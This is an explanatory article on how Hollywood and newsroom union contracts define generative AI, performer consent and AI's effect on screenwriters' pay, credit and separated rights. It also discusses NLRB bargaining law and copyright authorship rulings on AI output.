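# How collective bargaining agreements define AI use, authorship and consent

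## What is a collective bargaining agreement, and how does it reach AI?

A collective bargaining agreement is a binding contract between a union and one or more employers. It sets pay and working conditions for everyone in a defined group of jobs, called the bargaining unit. Since 2023, American unions of screenwriters, actors, directors and journalists have put rules about artificial intelligence into these contracts. The rules cover, for example, whether a chatbot's draft counts as a script and when a studio may copy an actor's voice. Because these rules come from contracts and not legislation, they generally bind only the parties that signed.

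### The parties and the term

The union signs the contract on behalf of the workers, and the contract covers everyone in the unit, including people who never joined the union. This holds even in the 27 states whose "right to work" laws let employees refuse to pay dues, according to *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations* from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that polices private-sector bargaining. The contract also binds the employers that signed it, called signatories.

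Hollywood's studios and streaming services bargain together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). Federal law allows this if every employer in the group agrees to be bound and the union consents, as the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* explains. The AMPTP negotiates separately with three unions. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) is really two unions, one in the West and one in the East, that share a contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement. SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors, stunt performers, announcers and other media workers. The Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors and members of their teams, such as assistant directors. The NewsGuild, the main union for journalists, instead bargains with each publisher separately, so its AI rules vary from newsroom to newsroom.

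Hollywood contracts usually run for three years. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract* (2026) reports that the studios asked the writers for a five-year contract in 2026 and got a four-year one. At each renewal, the parties sign a memorandum of agreement that records the changes to the existing contract. Terms that the 2026 talks did not amend stay as they were in 2023, according to the WGA's summary of the deal. To find the AI rules that apply to a screenwriter today, a reader therefore has to check both the 2023 agreement and the 2026 memorandum.

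During a contract's term, the employer cannot change a clause without the union's consent, and it may refuse to discuss changes the union wants. A definition of AI from the spring of 2026 can therefore stay in force until 2030, even if the technology changes. When a contract expires, its terms generally continue while the parties bargain over the next one.

### From a grievance to an award

A union that believes an employer has broken the contract usually starts by filing a grievance rather than a lawsuit. A grievance is a written complaint that identifies the clause and the facts. Representatives of both sides meet and try to settle. If they fail, the case can go to grievance arbitration, in which a neutral arbitrator hears the evidence, interprets the clause and issues a written award. Both sides have agreed in the contract to obey the award, and courts seldom reconsider the merits. Some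 contracts name the arbitrators in advance. In 2026 the writers and the studios added five names to their Los Angeles panel, dropped four, and agreed on five arbitrators for New York.

The arbitrator interprets the words the parties agreed on, so a definition can decide the case. If the clause covers "generative AI" and the employer bought another kind of software, the union may have nothing to enforce. Disputes over AI clauses have already gone to arbitration, including one over AI tools at the news publisher Politico, which ended in an award.

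An arbitrator decides whether an employer kept its contract, while the NLRB decides whether the employer met its legal duty to bargain. A single AI rollout can raise both issues, and an employer may face a complaint that it failed to bargain even if its contract has no AI clause.

### What an employer must negotiate

Under the National Labor Relations Act, employers and unions must bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment." Anything covered by that phrase is a mandatory subject. Before changing terms on a mandatory subject, an employer must bargain until the two sides agree or reach an impasse, a genuine deadlock. After an impasse, it may put its last offer into effect. The parties may also discuss permissive subjects, which fall outside the phrase, and write them into a contract, but neither side may insist on them to the point of impasse.

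The duty to bargain gives a union time, information and, where the contract permits it, the threat of a strike. It does not give the union a veto or require either side to agree to anything.

It is harder to settle whether a decision to replace people with software falls within the phrase. Two Supreme Court cases frame the argument, though neither involved a machine. In the first, *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964), a manufacturer in Emeryville, California, decided to contract out its maintenance work. It told the union four days before their contract expired, adding that talks on a new one would be "pointless." The contractor had promised savings from a smaller workforce, lower fringe benefits and less overtime. The Court held that the company should have bargained first, because somebody still had to do the same maintenance in the same plant, the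 company planned no capital investment, and labor costs were well suited to bargaining. The justices upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay.

Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wanted to confine it. In a concurrence that two other justices joined, he wrote that decisions such as investing in "labor-saving machinery" are at "the core of entrepreneurial control" and carry no duty to bargain, even when they end jobs. The concurrence is not binding, but it is a natural starting point for an employer that wants to install AI without negotiating.

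The U.S. Supreme Court moved toward Stewart's view in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). First National supplied about 35 workers to a Brooklyn nursing home, lost money on the job and quarreled with the home over a weekly fee. It then shut the operation on three days' notice to the employees and refused to bargain with their newly certified union. The Court distinguished decisions that barely touch employment, such as advertising and product design, from decisions that are almost wholly about it, such as work rules and the order of layoffs. The closure fell in between because it eliminated jobs for reasons unrelated to how the company treated its workers. An employer must bargain over an in-between decision only if the benefit to labor relations "outweighs the burden placed on the conduct of the business." The Court held that closing part of a business for purely economic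 reasons did not meet that test. In a footnote, it declined to take a view on several other kinds of decision, including automation.

The use of AI could fall on either side of this line. If a publisher has software write the same match reports its staff used to write, for the same pages, because the software is cheaper, that looks a lot like *Fibreboard*, with a program in place of the contractor. A studio that uses AI to make a kind of product it never made before can more plausibly claim to be changing the direction of its business. Many projects will do some of both, and the employer will hold most of the evidence about its own motives.

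The union's analogy is weakest on capital investment. Fibreboard invested nothing, whereas a company that spends heavily on an AI system can argue that it made the kind of capital commitment Stewart had in mind. A monthly chatbot subscription would support that argument much less. Unions can also cite two early cases in which the NLRB required bargaining before an employer automated printing work, but both predate *First National*, so their weight is uncertain.

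### Bargaining over effects

An employer that may make the decision alone must still bargain over its effects on the workers. First National did not contest this and reached a deal with the union on severance pay. The Court added that effects bargaining must take place "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time," which rules out merely notifying the union after the layoffs.

In decision bargaining, a newsroom union can argue that the publisher should not buy an AI tool, or should buy a different one. In effects bargaining, the purchase is already settled, so the union has far less to bargain with and the talks turn to severance, retraining or workload.

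Some decisions about AI are plainly about working conditions, whether or not the decision to buy it is. Marvin Kaplan, a former NLRB chair who now practices at a management-side law firm, says in Jackson Lewis' *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026) that the Board regulates how an employer uses AI, not the AI itself. An employer that tracks delivery trucks has to bargain over the monitoring and over what it will do with the data, such as whether it can discipline a driver who stops too long.

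### How a contract moves the line

Most employers ask for a management-rights clause, a list of things they may do without consulting the union. By accepting it, the union gives up some of its right to bargain while the contract lasts. The dispute is over how specific the clause has to be.

A trash-hauling company installed video cameras in its 400 trucks without bargaining, relying on a contract clause that let it "implement changes in equipment," according to Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Returns to Clear and Unmistakable Waiver Test* (2024). The Board found the clause too general and ordered the company to bargain. The decision, *Endurance Environmental Solutions*, restored an old rule that a union loses its right to bargain only through a "clear and unmistakable" waiver. It overruled a 2019 decision that had applied a looser test, "contract coverage," which requires only that the employer's action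 fall within the ordinary meaning of a power the contract grants. According to the NLRB's *Board Returns to 'Clear and Unmistakable Waiver' Standard*, the looser test had made it easier for employers to avoid bargaining. Under that test, a clause about "new equipment" or "methods of production" might cover an AI system that none of the negotiators had imagined.

In August 2026 Kaplan said the strict rule was still in force, though it conflicted with the federal appeals court in Washington. Kaplan warned employers not to assume that a general clause would cover AI. Most contracts Kaplan had seen contained no language about AI.

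The strict rule may not last. On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed a new member who gave the Board a Republican majority (Proskauer, 2026). *A New NLRB Majority*, from the law firm Taft, predicts that the Board will return to contract coverage within months rather than days. The new majority overturned its first precedent on September 23, but that case concerned workers' outbursts, not waivers, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

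A union has good reason to name AI in the contract, because the legal default shifts with the Board's membership while a signed clause holds for its full term. But a clause that expressly lets the employer introduce AI may clearly waive the union's right to bargain over that decision, which a vague clause would not do. In Kaplan's view, the employer would generally still have to bargain over the effects.

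### From the 2023 strikes to the 2026 contracts

The directors settled first in 2023, without a strike. Their deal specified that generative AI could not replace the duties of DGA members, according to Playback's *DGA ratifies new contract, will not join WGA on picket lines*. The writers had walked out on May 2, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and stayed out for 148 days. *Hollywood screenwriters' deal hints at future labor battles* (Coyle, 2023) reported that the studios thought it too early to bargain over AI and preferred to wait until 2026. The studios gave way. *WGA's new labor contract is finally a sealed deal* (Pulliam-Moore, 2023) reported that the writers approved the contract almost unanimously. The media executive Barry Diller was unimpressed, saying the writers had ended up with "a paragraph that protected nothing from no one."

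The actors struck for 118 days, from July 14 to November 9. Their vote was the closest of the three, with more than a fifth of ballots against, by SAG-AFTRA's count. In 2025 the union extended AI consent rules to its advertising contracts, which members approved with 96.9% of the vote.

The 2026 round of bargaining was quiet. The writers reached a tentative deal on April 4, after less than a month of talks (Ulaby, 2026, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*), and the WGA announced ratification on April 24 (WGA, 2026). The actors ratified their contract on June 4 (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). The directors ratified theirs on June 25 (TheWrap, *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*), though the union's own statement does not include a vote count (DGA, 2026).

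| Union | Ratification | In favor | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGA | June 23, 2023 | 87% | 6,728 of 16,321 | Playback |
| WGA | October 9, 2023 | 99% | about 9,000 votes | Pulliam-Moore; Broadcast |
| SAG-AFTRA | December 5, 2023 | 78.33% | 38.15% | SAG-AFTRA |
| WGA | April 24, 2026 | 90.38% | 4,738 of more than 11,000 | WGA; Broadcast |
| SAG-AFTRA | June 4, 2026 | 91.42% | 19.25% | TheWrap |
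| DGA | June 25, 2026 | "overwhelmingly" | no figure | DGA |

Turnout among writers and actors fell by about half between the two rounds, so the high approval rates of 2026 reflect the views of a minority of members. The writers' contract runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030. The actors' and directors' contracts run from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030.

### A technology, a human role, a permission

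While the actors were still on strike, Reynolds observed in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* that the three unions were approaching AI differently. The writers' 2023 contract defines generative AI, distinguishes it from older software, and specifies how AI-generated material affects pay and credit. In a dispute, the arbitrator has to determine what kind of system produced the text, and the definition may become outdated as systems change.

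The directors' contract requires employers to assign DGA members' duties to a person, and generative AI is not a person. This wording depends much less on how the software works, but it is hard to decide what those duties consist of and how much of them a machine can take over before the person with the title is no longer doing the job.

The actors mainly needed to define what a performer has agreed to let a studio do with a digital copy of their face or voice. A dispute over this permission depends on what the studio disclosed and what the performer accepted, and may also depend on whether the performer could realistically have refused. During the 2023 talks, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, objected to a studio proposal as "fictional consent" because, by his account, actors would sign away rights for a whole franchise on their first day of work.

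The contracts also mix these approaches. The writers' agreement deals closely with the technology, but it also requires writers to get the company's consent before using generative AI on a script.

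## What do the contracts count as generative AI?

The rule that writers need a company's consent before using generative AI (GAI) applies only to software the contract counts as GAI. The memorandum the WGA (2023) signed with the studios defines GAI in Article 72, paragraph A. The term "generally refers to" a subset of AI that "learns patterns from data and produces content, including written material," from those patterns. The parties gave ChatGPT, Llama, MidJourney and Dall-E as examples. They excluded "traditional AI," meaning technologies such as those used in computer-generated imagery and visual effects, and software programmed for "operational and analytical functions."

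In their 2026 memorandum, the WGA and the studios amended only paragraph G of Article 72, which deals with meetings and with licenses to train AI, so the 2023 definition still applies (WGA, 2026).

SAG-AFTRA has used nearly the same core definition of generative AI in several contracts, but changed the details each time. The film and television version is in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023). In May 2025, SAG-AFTRA (2025) signed a commercials contract with the advertising industry's Joint Policy Committee. The union was negotiating its video game contract that month, and TheWrap's *IMA Comparison Chart* (2025) reproduces the definition from those talks.

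| Contract | Products named | Excluded as traditional AI | "Regardless of its name" clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | ChatGPT, Llama, MidJourney, Dall-E | Technologies "such as those used in CGI and VFX"; software for "operational and analytical functions" | No |
| Film and TV actors, 2023 | ChatGPT4, MidJourney, Dall-E2 | Technologies "programmed to perform specific functions," such as those already used in production | Yes |
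| Commercials, 2025 | The actors' three, plus Sora, Veo, ElevenLabs | As for film and TV actors | No |
| Video games, May 2025 text | The same six | Technologies programmed for specific functions in game production, "such as character animation" | Yes |

Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) describes extensive changes to the digital replica rules in the film and television actors' 2026 contract but mentions no new definition of generative AI.

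### Mechanism and output

The phrase "learns patterns from data" defines GAI by how it works. It separates machine learning from software whose rules a programmer wrote by hand, so a program that assembled plots from fixed templates would not be GAI, even if it produced screenplays. The phrase excludes little else, because spam filters and speech recognition also learn patterns from data. The writers' definition adds that GAI "may employ algorithmic methods," which doesn't narrow it, since all software uses algorithms.

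The guild's plain-language summaries could mislead a writer about this boundary. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes GAI as AI that produces content, but does not mention that it learns. WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, describes programs built from "vast amounts of training data" that run on "massive data centers." Article 72 can cover a small model on a laptop, even though such a model does not fit the guide's description.

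The phrase "produces content" defines generative AI by its output, so it has to distinguish a chatbot from a spam filter. The parties did not define "content." A screenplay or a picture clearly qualifies and a probability probably does not, but a lot of office software produces something in between, such as a transcript or a paragraph explaining a score. The writers added "including written material," which makes clear that text can count as content.

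### Examples and exclusions

The named products let an arbitrator ask whether a disputed tool is more like ChatGPT or more like a noise filter. The 2023 lists contain text and image generators. The 2025 lists add Sora and Veo, which make video, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. Each list begins with "e.g.," so leaving a product off does not exclude it. The names are only a rough guide, because a company such as ElevenLabs can sell ordinary audio software alongside a voice generator.

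The writers' exclusion depends on the kind of work the software does (visual effects, operations or analysis), while the actors' depends on how specialized the software is, with tools "already used during all stages of motion picture production" as the example.

Both exclusions use the word "programmed," which is hard to apply to modern software. Engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing out its rules, so a union could argue that nobody "programmed" it to do anything. A studio would reply that engineers who build and train a tool for one job have programmed it in the ordinary sense. The studio's reading is more natural. The parties to the commercials contract acknowledged that long-used production tools "may have components that use artificial intelligence."

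The phrase "specific functions" is a bigger risk for the actors, because almost every product on the market has a specific function. A studio could classify a program that generates only crowd voices as traditional AI. The union's best reply is that the parties named MidJourney, an image generator, as GAI in their list of examples, so "specific" must mean something narrower than "limited to one kind of output."

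It is also unclear how the contracts treat a tool that studios have used for years, such as an editing program, when an update adds a generative feature. The commercials contract comes closest to settling this, though in its section on digital replicas and not in its definition of GAI. It lets producers keep using historically used technologies, including "future versions, updated generations, or subsequent iterations," as long as the use is "consistent with historical practices." An advertiser could therefore install the update, but would have trouble relying on this clause to generate a performance if nobody had used the older versions that way.

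In the video game talks, the employers wanted more certainty. Their May 2025 offer, published by SAG-AFTRA (2025), defined "Processing Practices" by listing more than 15 purposes, including noise reduction, color correction, character rigging and animation cleanup. The ratified contract exempts such practices from the new consent and pay requirements, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. This kind of exclusion depends on the task, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer programmed the noise filter or trained it. But the employers' list was expressly "without limitation" and included "effects" and "extending." An employer might try to classify a good deal of synthetic audio as "extending."

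The "regardless of its name" sentence prevents an employer from avoiding the rules by calling its generator something else. It does not cover software that works in a new way, because the technology must still be "consistent with the foregoing definition." The commercials contract omits the sentence, but an advertiser who argued that a new name exempted its generator would have a weak case, because the definition is based on how the technology works and what it produces.

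### Why both sides accepted loose wording

The writers' and the film actors' definitions of GAI both begin by acknowledging that definitions "vary." Nearby clauses suggest why the parties settled for that. In paragraph F of Article 72, the writers and studios called the legal landscape "uncertain and rapidly developing" and reserved their rights on anything the article did not expressly address. Each studio also agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, on request, to discuss its use of GAI. The actors won the same meetings, plus a promise to start negotiating over the GAI section six months before the contract expired.

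Both sides expected to return to the subject. SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* called the 2023 film and television terms "an important starting point." In television animation, the union secured regular AI meetings with producers, and SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) told members that the parties would not wait for the next contract to make adjustments.

The loose wording also helped both sides. The unions got coverage of products that did not exist in 2023, as long as those products learn from data and produce content. The studios could keep using their existing tools without clearing every effects shot with a union. A precise technical definition would have been risky for both, since it could have become obsolete within a year or covered much of postproduction.

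The distinction between traditional AI and GAI affects only some of the rules. Under paragraph B, neither is a writer, and nothing that either produces is literary material. The distinction matters in the later paragraphs, which cover disclosure, pay and credit when a company gives a writer GAI text, and the consent a writer needs to use GAI. For actors, the GAI definition matters mainly for the rules on synthetic performers and training. In television animation, a producer that uses GAI to create any synthetic voice, even for a nonhuman character, must notify the union and bargain with it.

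Digital replicas have their own definitions. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Interactive* (2024) explains that the union's contracts treat replicas and GAI as separate types of AI. A studio that copies a background actor's face needs consent whether or not the software counts as GAI, because the replica rules refer only to "digital technology."

### Contracts that leave AI undefined

All of these definitions describe GAI as a kind of artificial intelligence, a term the negotiators did not define. This matters more in other contracts, which may contain no definition at all. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* reports "strong protections against AI in multiple Online Media contracts," but journalists, whose unions bargain publisher by publisher, have no shared definition comparable to Article 72. If a clause restricts "AI" without defining it, an arbitrator will usually start from the term's ordinary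 meaning and may consider what the negotiators told each other. That can help a union, because the ordinary meaning of AI is broader than GAI and does not exclude traditional tools.

### Four ordinary tools

Under paragraph E of Article 72, a company may not require a writer to use a generative AI (GAI) program that generates literary material. It may require a GAI program that does not generate written material, and the parties give the example of "a GAI program that detects potential copyright infringement or plagiarism." They call this detector GAI, although they excluded analytical software from the term four paragraphs earlier. The two passages are consistent if a detector built on a generative model counts as GAI and one that uses older text matching counts as traditional AI.

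The company can require the detector whether or not it counts as GAI, so the label matters mostly to the writer. Paragraph D requires the company's consent before a writer uses GAI and makes no exception for programs that do not write. Read literally, it requires a writer to get permission before running a draft through such a detector to check for accidental copying. Under the actors' definition, the same detector is probably traditional AI because it has one specific function, so the two contracts would classify it differently.

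Meeting transcription software learns from recordings and produces written text, so on a literal reading it is GAI under the writers' contract. A studio would argue that taking minutes is an operational function and that the words came from the people in the room. That argument is good for a plain transcript but much weaker if the product also writes a summary or suggests story ideas, because those are new written material. The exclusion for specific functions in the actors' contract would cover a plain transcriber more easily.

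In guidance updated on November 13, 2026, the WGA tells writers to refuse AI transcription of a pitch meeting, because a transcript amounts to leaving "free written material behind." This advice doesn't depend on the definition of generative AI, since the same objection would apply to a human stenographer.

Suppose an effects company trains a model on an actor's early films and uses it to make the actor's face look younger, frame by frame. The tool looks like GAI because it learns patterns and produces images, but it also looks like traditional AI because it creates a visual effect. The parties wrote no rule for a tool that fits both descriptions. Under the writers' contract, the exclusion probably applies, because it names visual effects technology and sets no limit on how that technology works. The actors' wording leaves more room for argument. De-aging is a specific function that studios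 were performing before 2023, but a union could argue that using a general image generator for de-aging does not make it traditional AI.

Whether a tool counts as generative AI may not matter much to the actor. The 2023 film contract has a separate rule on digital alteration, which applies whatever software the studio uses. It generally requires consent but exempts scenes that remain "substantially as scripted", as well as cosmetic changes and visual effects. A studio would surely invoke these exemptions. The commercials contract is stricter about results. A producer who uses a digital replica to change a performer's hair color, eye color or accent needs further consent unless the performer has already agreed to that change, but changing a shirt's color or adding an echo requires no further consent. Making a performer's face look younger would seem to fall under the same rule as changing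 hair or eye color.

Box-office forecasting software would count as traditional AI under both contracts. It learns patterns from old scripts and ticket sales, but a dollar figure is hardly "content," and forecasting is an analytical function. The exclusion in the actors' contract also supports this classification, since the production stages it lists include distribution and marketing.

Suppose the product also explains its forecast in a memo that says the second act is too slow. The memo is written material, and according to the WGA's guide for members, employers must disclose AI-generated notes. One subscription could therefore supply a number from traditional AI and a memo from GAI. A producer could also ask ChatGPT for the forecast instead of using specialist software. Both unions' contracts name ChatGPT as GAI, and nobody programmed it specifically to predict ticket sales, so the same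 forecast could count as traditional AI or GAI depending on which program the producer used. Classifying the output is even harder when a system selects its own tools.

The contracts probably differ most on generators built for a single creative job. A program trained only to write scene descriptions is GAI under Article 72, because writing scenes is neither operational nor analytical work. Under the actors' wording, a studio could at least argue that the program performs a "specific function" and is therefore excluded. A model that animates a character from a typed instruction could also be treated differently in games and film. Game employers can point to "character animation" in their contract's exclusion, while a film studio would have to argue that the model is a form of CGI.

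## Who is the author when a scriptwriter or studio uses AI?

Once a program counts as generative AI (GAI), paragraphs B to E of Article 72 determine how the text it produces affects a scriptwriter's pay and credit.

### A writer has to be a person

The WGA and the studios had already defined a film writer in their 2020 agreement as "a person" whom a company employs to write literary material, and had excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of it. A chatbot probably would not have met that definition. Paragraph B removed the doubt by specifying that AI is not a person, so it cannot be a "writer" and its text is not literary material.

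Most of what the contract gives a writer depends on the term "literary material," which includes stories, treatments, outlines, dialogue and screenplays. A company that hires someone to write any of these generally owes minimum pay and contributions to the pension and health plans, and the writer can compete for screen credit. The company owes nobody anything for material that a program produces.

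Paragraph B therefore stops a studio from naming a chatbot as a co-writer to shrink a person's share of the credit. On its own, though, it would have let a studio generate a screenplay for almost nothing, hand it to a writer and pay only for a rewrite, which Paragraph C is meant to prevent.

### Assigned material, source material and separated rights

Paragraph C applies when a company gives a writer unpublished text produced by generative AI and instructs the writer to base a script on it. The company must disclose where the text came from and disregard the text when determining the writer's pay, credit and "separated rights."

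A writer's pay depends partly on assigned material, which is what a company gives the writer to work from. If the company assigns none, the contract adds a supplement to the screenplay fee, because the writer has to invent a plot instead of starting with one, as in adapting a novel. GAI text does not count as assigned material, so a company can't use it to avoid the supplement or turn a screenplay job into a cheaper rewrite.

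WGA's *Survival Guide* defines source material, generally, as material written outside the guild's jurisdiction or already exploited, such as a novel or a produced play. GAI text would fit that definition fairly well, because paragraph B says it is not literary material. Under the credit rules in WGA's *Appendix A*, the first writer to adapt source material that contains a narrative cannot receive story credit, so the first writer to adapt a GAI narrative would lose that credit. Paragraph C prevents this by providing that GAI text is not source material either.

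Separated rights belong to the writer of an original story, even though the studio owns the copyright in the script. WGA's *Theatrical Separated Rights* describes them for films. The writer may publish the script or a book based on it, may stage the story if the studio has not done so within a set time, and receives payments for sequels. If the studio hasn't produced the script within five years and isn't actively developing it, the writer has two years to buy it back. To qualify, a writer must create an original story and receive a credit that covers the story. A writer who starts from story material created outside the guild's jurisdiction usually qualifies only by creating a substantially different story. Under paragraph C, GAI text can't disqualify the writer.

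This removes an obstacle but doesn't give anyone the rights. If a writer keeps an AI-generated plot and improves only the dialogue, the studio could argue that the writer never created an original story. I think most arbitrators would find that the union has the better argument, because in the contract's own example, a writer who only rewrites an AI screenplay remains eligible for the rights.

Paragraph C has a small gap because it mentions only GAI. A writer who received an outline from an older kind of program that fills in plot templates could not rely on the paragraph's protections.

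### What Writer A earns

The negotiators wrote two examples into paragraph C. In Example 1, a company gives Writer A an unpublished AI screenplay, with no other material, and tells A to rewrite it. The company later gives A's version to Writer B for another rewrite.

The example cites the applicable lines of the pay scale so readers can insert current figures. The figures below come from AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) and cover May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2027. A high-budget film is one that costs at least $5 million.

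| Minimum payment | High budget | Low budget |
|---|---|---|
| Screenplay, excluding treatment | $103,822 | $50,448 |
| Supplement for no assigned material | $23,077 | $11,542 |
| **Writer A's total** | **$126,899** | **$61,990** |
| Plain rewrite, which is also Writer B's minimum | $46,152 | $30,273 |
| Difference between A's total and a plain rewrite | $80,747 | $31,717 |

On a high-budget film, A earns 2.75 times the rewrite fee. At the rates in WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026), the studio also makes benefit contributions of 27.75% of pay, which widen the gap by about $22,400.

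A's total also equals the union's minimum for an original screenplay without a treatment, so the studio saves nothing on A's minimum fee by generating a draft first. This part of the rule may not matter to a well-known writer who charges far more than the minimum, but the credit and the separated rights still would.

The WGA (2026) memorandum created a "page-one rewrite" rate of $57,500 for high-budget films, for when a company directs a writer to replace all or substantially all of a screenplay. A studio looking for a middle price should not be able to use this rate for an AI screenplay, because the rate applies to an "assigned screenplay," and an AI screenplay is not assigned material when the company calculates pay.

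Writer A may also be entitled to a paid rewrite. The 2026 contract guarantees one to a writer hired for a first draft at 225% of the minimum or less. If A counts as the first writer for this purpose too, the studio owes another $46,152, for a total of $173,051. Example 1 does not mention this guarantee, and the studio could argue that it hired A to rewrite, not to write a first draft.

Writer B is treated like any other writer hired for a rewrite. B earns the rewrite minimum, and the guild must consider A's screenplay when it decides B's credit, but it does not consider the AI draft. If 40 pages of the program's dialogue remain after both rewrites, they count as A's contribution, which B could reasonably resent.

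The result changes if the AI screenplay adapts a novel and the studio gives A both the screenplay and the novel. The novel still counts as assigned material and source material, so A loses the supplement and faces the usual limits on story credit for an adaptation. A should still earn $103,822, because the contract disregards the AI screenplay, which is the only material that could have made this a rewrite.

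Example 2 applies the same method to television. If a company supplies an AI-generated story and asks for a teleplay, it must pay for both. For an hour of network prime time, that is $47,460 instead of $31,225.

### When the writer uses the program

The parties adopted a different rule for writers who use generative AI (GAI) themselves. If a writer uses it with the company's consent, or incorporates its output in a script, the result "shall be considered literary material and not material 'produced' by GAI." The writer earns the normal fee and can seek credit as usual.

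Under this conversion rule, the status of a page depends on who used the program and with whose permission. If a studio executive asks ChatGPT for a car chase, the contract does not count the output as literary material, but it does count the same scene if a writer generates it with consent and puts it in a script. The contract sets no minimum human share and provides no test for one. A studio could argue that someone who typed one prompt and delivered the output was not "preparing" written material, but it would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of that word.

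Much under this rule depends on consent, which paragraph D lets the company give or withhold. The writer must also follow the company's AI policies, and the company can reject a particular use. The parties did not specify what happens to a script if the writer never asks for consent. The studio would argue that the AI passages are not literary material and that the writer broke the contract. The union would reply that a program which supplied one scene did not "produce" the screenplay. The union's argument looks strong for a script with light AI use, but it would be much weaker for a writer who secretly submitted a mostly generated draft.

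The rule fits badly with scripts that writers create on speculation, because no company is involved yet to give consent. Paragraph D makes a later purchase subject to the buyer's AI policies, so the buyer can refuse the script or ask how the writer made it. It is unclear whether the AI-assisted passages become literary material when the script is sold.

Paragraph E bars a company from requiring a writer to operate ChatGPT. The company can still require the writer to work on ChatGPT's output, because paragraph C expressly covers cases where a company instructs a writer to do so. A writer who objects to AI drafts on principle has to turn down the job or negotiate a personal exemption.

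The parties also left a gap between the programs that a company may require writers to use and those that it may not. A research assistant that writes factual memos fits neither group, because it generates written material that is not obviously literary. A studio could argue that it may require one because a memo on submarine crews is not a story, an outline or dialogue. The union could answer that the parties listed what companies may require and that memos are not on the list. The studio's reading is closer to the agreement's wording, since nothing in the ban covers such a program.

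### Publishing the AI text first

Paragraph C covers only GAI text that has not been "previously published or exploited." The condition follows the contract's general treatment of existing works, such as novels, but a studio could avoid paragraph C by posting an AI novella online a day before assigning it to a screenwriter as a published work. The writer would lose the $23,077 supplement and, in most cases, the story credit and separated rights.

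The companies therefore promised not to publish or exploit GAI text "for the purposes of evading this provision." The Monday novella would plainly break that promise, but a studio that runs a real business in AI-written web serials probably would not break it by adapting one that has found an audience. Cases between these are harder, and the union would have to prove the company's purpose from evidence such as timing, sales and internal emails. The promise also covers only what the company itself does. If a studio buys the film rights to an AI novel that a stranger published a year earlier, it has not evaded the provision, and the novel counts against the writer like any other book.

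### What the union's summaries change

Under the 2023 WGA deal, a studio may still use AI to generate a screenplay, as one has at the start of Example 1, but the parties agreed that what AI writes is not "literary material." The WGA's summary of the deal therefore told members that "AI can't write or rewrite literary material." LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* likewise reported that companies could not use AI as a writer or to rewrite material. Both sound like a ban on generating scripts, but the rule concerns how the output is classified.

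John Rogers, a board member of the WGA West, told LAist that the rule served a larger philosophical point as well as protecting pay. That is a fair defense, because refusing to call a program a writer has value to writers even where it doesn't stop anyone from using the program. But a member who relied on the summary to file a grievance just because an AI draft existed would probably lose.

The summaries also describe the duty to disclose more broadly than the agreement does. According to the WGA's current web page and its 2023 summary, a company must tell writers whether "any materials" it gives them are AI-generated or incorporate AI-generated material. The union's guide for members extends this to AI-generated notes.

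Under paragraph C, the duty to disclose arises only if the company gives the writer unpublished written material that GAI produced and instructs the writer to base a script on it. This excludes concept art from an image generator, which isn't written, and a factual briefing that the writer may ignore. Whether notes on a draft qualify is more arguable. A scene-by-scene outline of a new third act could be the basis for the next draft, but a note such as "make the sister funnier" could not. The text does not specify whether the duty covers documents that contain only some AI passages, or whether the company must disclose before the writer accepts the job.

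The union may have other grounds for demanding more information, and some studios may follow the broader practice. But the 2023 summary says that the memorandum controls if the two conflict.

### Copyright asks a different question

Film and television scripts are usually "works made for hire," so copyright law treats the studio that commissioned them, rather than the person the contract calls the writer, as their author and first owner. The writer has pay, credit and separated rights because the union bargained for them.

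Copyright law does, however, require a work to begin with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system named as its only author. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal. Thaler also argued that the picture was a work made for hire, with the machine as the employee. The court rejected this because a human must be the original author, even if the law then treats an employer as the author. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place.

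Thaler had disclaimed any human contribution, so the court did not need to decide how much authorship requires. The Copyright Office addressed that question in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (2025). It concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output to be its author. A person can own what they wrote themselves, their creative changes to AI output, and a creative selection or arrangement of it. Using AI to assist human work does not forfeit protection for the human part. The Office decides these questions case by case, and applicants must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim.

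A court could disagree with the Office's conclusions about heavy prompting. Jason Allen, who used at least 624 prompts to make an image with Midjourney, sued over the issue in Colorado in 2024.

The same script can therefore have one status under the union agreement and another under copyright law. If a writer, with the studio's consent, writes the first two acts of a film, has a chatbot draft the third and barely changes that draft, the entire screenplay is literary material under the conversion rule. The writer earns $126,899 if the project is original and high-budget, and the studio can't reduce that fee because a chatbot drafted the third act. In a copyright registration, the studio would claim the first two acts, the writer's changes to the third and perhaps the arrangement of the whole, but it would have to exclude the generated text. A rival that copied the first act would infringe,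 but one that copied only generated lines from the third might not, unless it also took characters or plot that the writer had created.

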